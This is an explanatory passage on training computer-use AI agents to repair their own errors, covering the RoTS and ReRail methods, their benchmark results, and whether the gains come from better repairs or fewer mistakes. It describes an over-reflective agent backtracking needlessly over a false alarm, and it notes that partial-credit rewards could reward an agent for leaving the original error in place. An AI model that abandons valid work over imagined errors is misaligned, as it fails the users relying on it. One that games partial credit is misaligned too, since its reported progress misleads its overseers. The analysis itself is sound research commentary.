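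Repairing failed runs improved recovery more than branching from fragile steps did, and combining the two worked better than either alone. The number of reflective steps was the same throughout, so the improvement came from their content. The advice itself made only a modest difference to the repairs. Qwen3-VL-Plus completed 46.1% of tasks after an error with the advice and 44.3% without it.

The full training set had 800,000 steps. The larger of the two resulting models, RoTS-32B, completed 47.4% of OSWorld tasks, compared with 34.1% for OpenCUA-32B, which starts from the same base model. RoTS-32B was also more consistent, completing 33.8% of tasks in all four of its runs, compared with 15.5% for OpenCUA-32B.

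After a grounding failure, RoTS-32B completed 42.7% of tasks, 7.5 percentage points above the average of five strong agents. After an action with no effect, its advantage was 11.3 points. Practice at reflection probably helps less with grounding failures because the agent still has to locate the target accurately when it tries again.

### How much reflection is too much

Bu and colleagues also varied the share of reflective steps while keeping the total at 100,000. The model completed 18.5% of OSWorld tasks with no reflective steps, 21.4% when they made up 10% of the data, and 14.8% when they made up 30%.

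The RoTS paper suggests that too much reflective data leads to ineffective reflection. In one run, the full-size RoTS model was looking for discounted shirts when a web page failed to load completely. The agent decided it was on the wrong page and went back twice, although it could have continued from where it was. This is the same problem as a checker's false alarms. If nearly a third of an agent's training steps follow a mistake, it may learn to expect mistakes far more often than it makes them.

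The 30% mixture also had 20,000 fewer ordinary steps than the 10% mixture, which may explain part of the drop. The best share probably depends on the model and how often it errs, so the 10% that worked best for one small model may not be best for others.

Most of the benefit came from training on fairly short repairs. Without reflective data, the model completed 12.1% of tasks after an error. Training on examples where the agent finished the task within five steps of the error raised this to 20.7%, and including longer examples raised it only to 22.1%. But in the test, the model takes over at most five steps after the error, so the results may understate the value of practice with errors that stay hidden for longer.

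### Hints that disappear before training

Hu and colleagues designed ReRail for those longer delays. It builds workflows whose correct intermediate values are known, so software can find the root cause of a failed run by comparing its values with the correct ones. ReRail then replays the run up to a point between 0 and 25 steps after the error.

From there, the base model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, tries to complete the task with a hint that identifies the step that went wrong. If eight attempts fail, the next hint adds the evidence that conflicts with the agent's work, and after eight more failures, a third hint also identifies the affected data. In the spreadsheet example, the hints might point to the click on Save a Copy, then to the old figures in the original file, and finally to the rows that need correcting. If all 24 attempts fail, a separate teacher model gets one attempt with the fullest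 hint.

ReRail keeps the first attempt that passes the task's automatic checks. It then removes the hint from the training example, along with any information from the hint that the agent repeated in its reasoning, so the model learns to produce the repair from the history alone, as it must in ordinary work. The training set contains 8,577 repairs.

Training on these repairs could raise scores only because the model sees more of the same workflows, so Hu and colleagues trained a control copy of the base model on the same amount of text from successful runs of those workflows. In the table, recovery results are averages over the six takeover depths. A task counts as completed if the model finished it in at least one of three runs.

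| Training data | Errors noticed | Partial credit after its own error | Completed after its own error | MyPCBench, clean start | Odysseys, clean start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 19.9% | 5.0% | 0.2% | 9.2% | 24.1% |
| Successful runs | 23.6% | 10.7% | 0.3% | 13.8% | 28.4% |
| Repairs | 35.2% | 16.1% | 1.9% | 24.5% | 34.9% |

Training on the repairs helped more than training on the successful runs on every measure. It also helped on Odysseys, a set of live web tasks from outside the training environment. But full recovery was still rare. The trained model completed 4.7% of tasks when it took over immediately after the error, and none when it took over 20 or more steps later.

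The "own errors" in this test were made by the base model. The trained model did better on failures by other agents. Starting immediately after an error by Kimi-K3, the trained model completed 16.6% of tasks, compared with 11.6% for Kimi-K3. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that the recovery skill transfers. But they don't report how the untrained base model does on Kimi-K3's failures, and any different agent might avoid some of the mistakes that Kimi-K3 tends to repeat.

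### Better repairs or better first attempts?

Practice at repairing errors raised the clean-start score by 15.3 percentage points but full recovery by only 1.7. The recovery test is much harder, since it uses longer workflows that the base model had already failed. The trained model may also be repairing many small errors during its clean-start runs. The recovery test can't measure this because it is built from uncorrected errors.

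The trained model may just as well be making fewer errors to begin with. Each training example continues to the end of the task, so it teaches ordinary work as well as repair. The repairs may also cover harder workflows than the successful runs do, because successful runs exist only for tasks that some agent finished. Some of the examples come from the teacher, and the model may have gained from imitating it. Hu and colleagues list 3,350 teacher attempts in their budget, so the teacher could have supplied up to 39% of the repairs.

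A completion rate alone can't separate fewer errors from more repairs. Researchers would have to count both in clean-start runs before and after training.

The rise in awareness from 19.9% to 35.2% is also hard to interpret because every run in that test contains an error. A model that reported errors more often, without getting better at telling when one had occurred, would score higher too. The better clean-start scores suggest that the benefits of training outweighed the harm from any extra false alarms.

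### Learning from rewards

RoTS and ReRail both train by imitation. In reinforcement learning, the agent instead tries tasks, and training makes the actions that led to a reward more likely. The agent could in principle discover repairs that no recording contains, but training can reinforce a repair only after the agent has made one. Wu and colleagues argue that agents trained on successful recordings rarely make repairs. Bu and colleagues also cite sparse rewards and the limits of the base model as obstacles, though they plan to try reinforcement learning.

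ReRail's results show how sparse the rewards could be. On its own failures, the untrained model completed the task in at least one of three attempts in only 0.2% of cases, so a reward for full completion would have nothing to reinforce in the other 99.8%. After training on repairs, there would still be nothing to reinforce in about 98% of cases. Partial credit would provide more to learn from, but it could also reward an agent for completing the easy parts of a task while leaving the original error in place.
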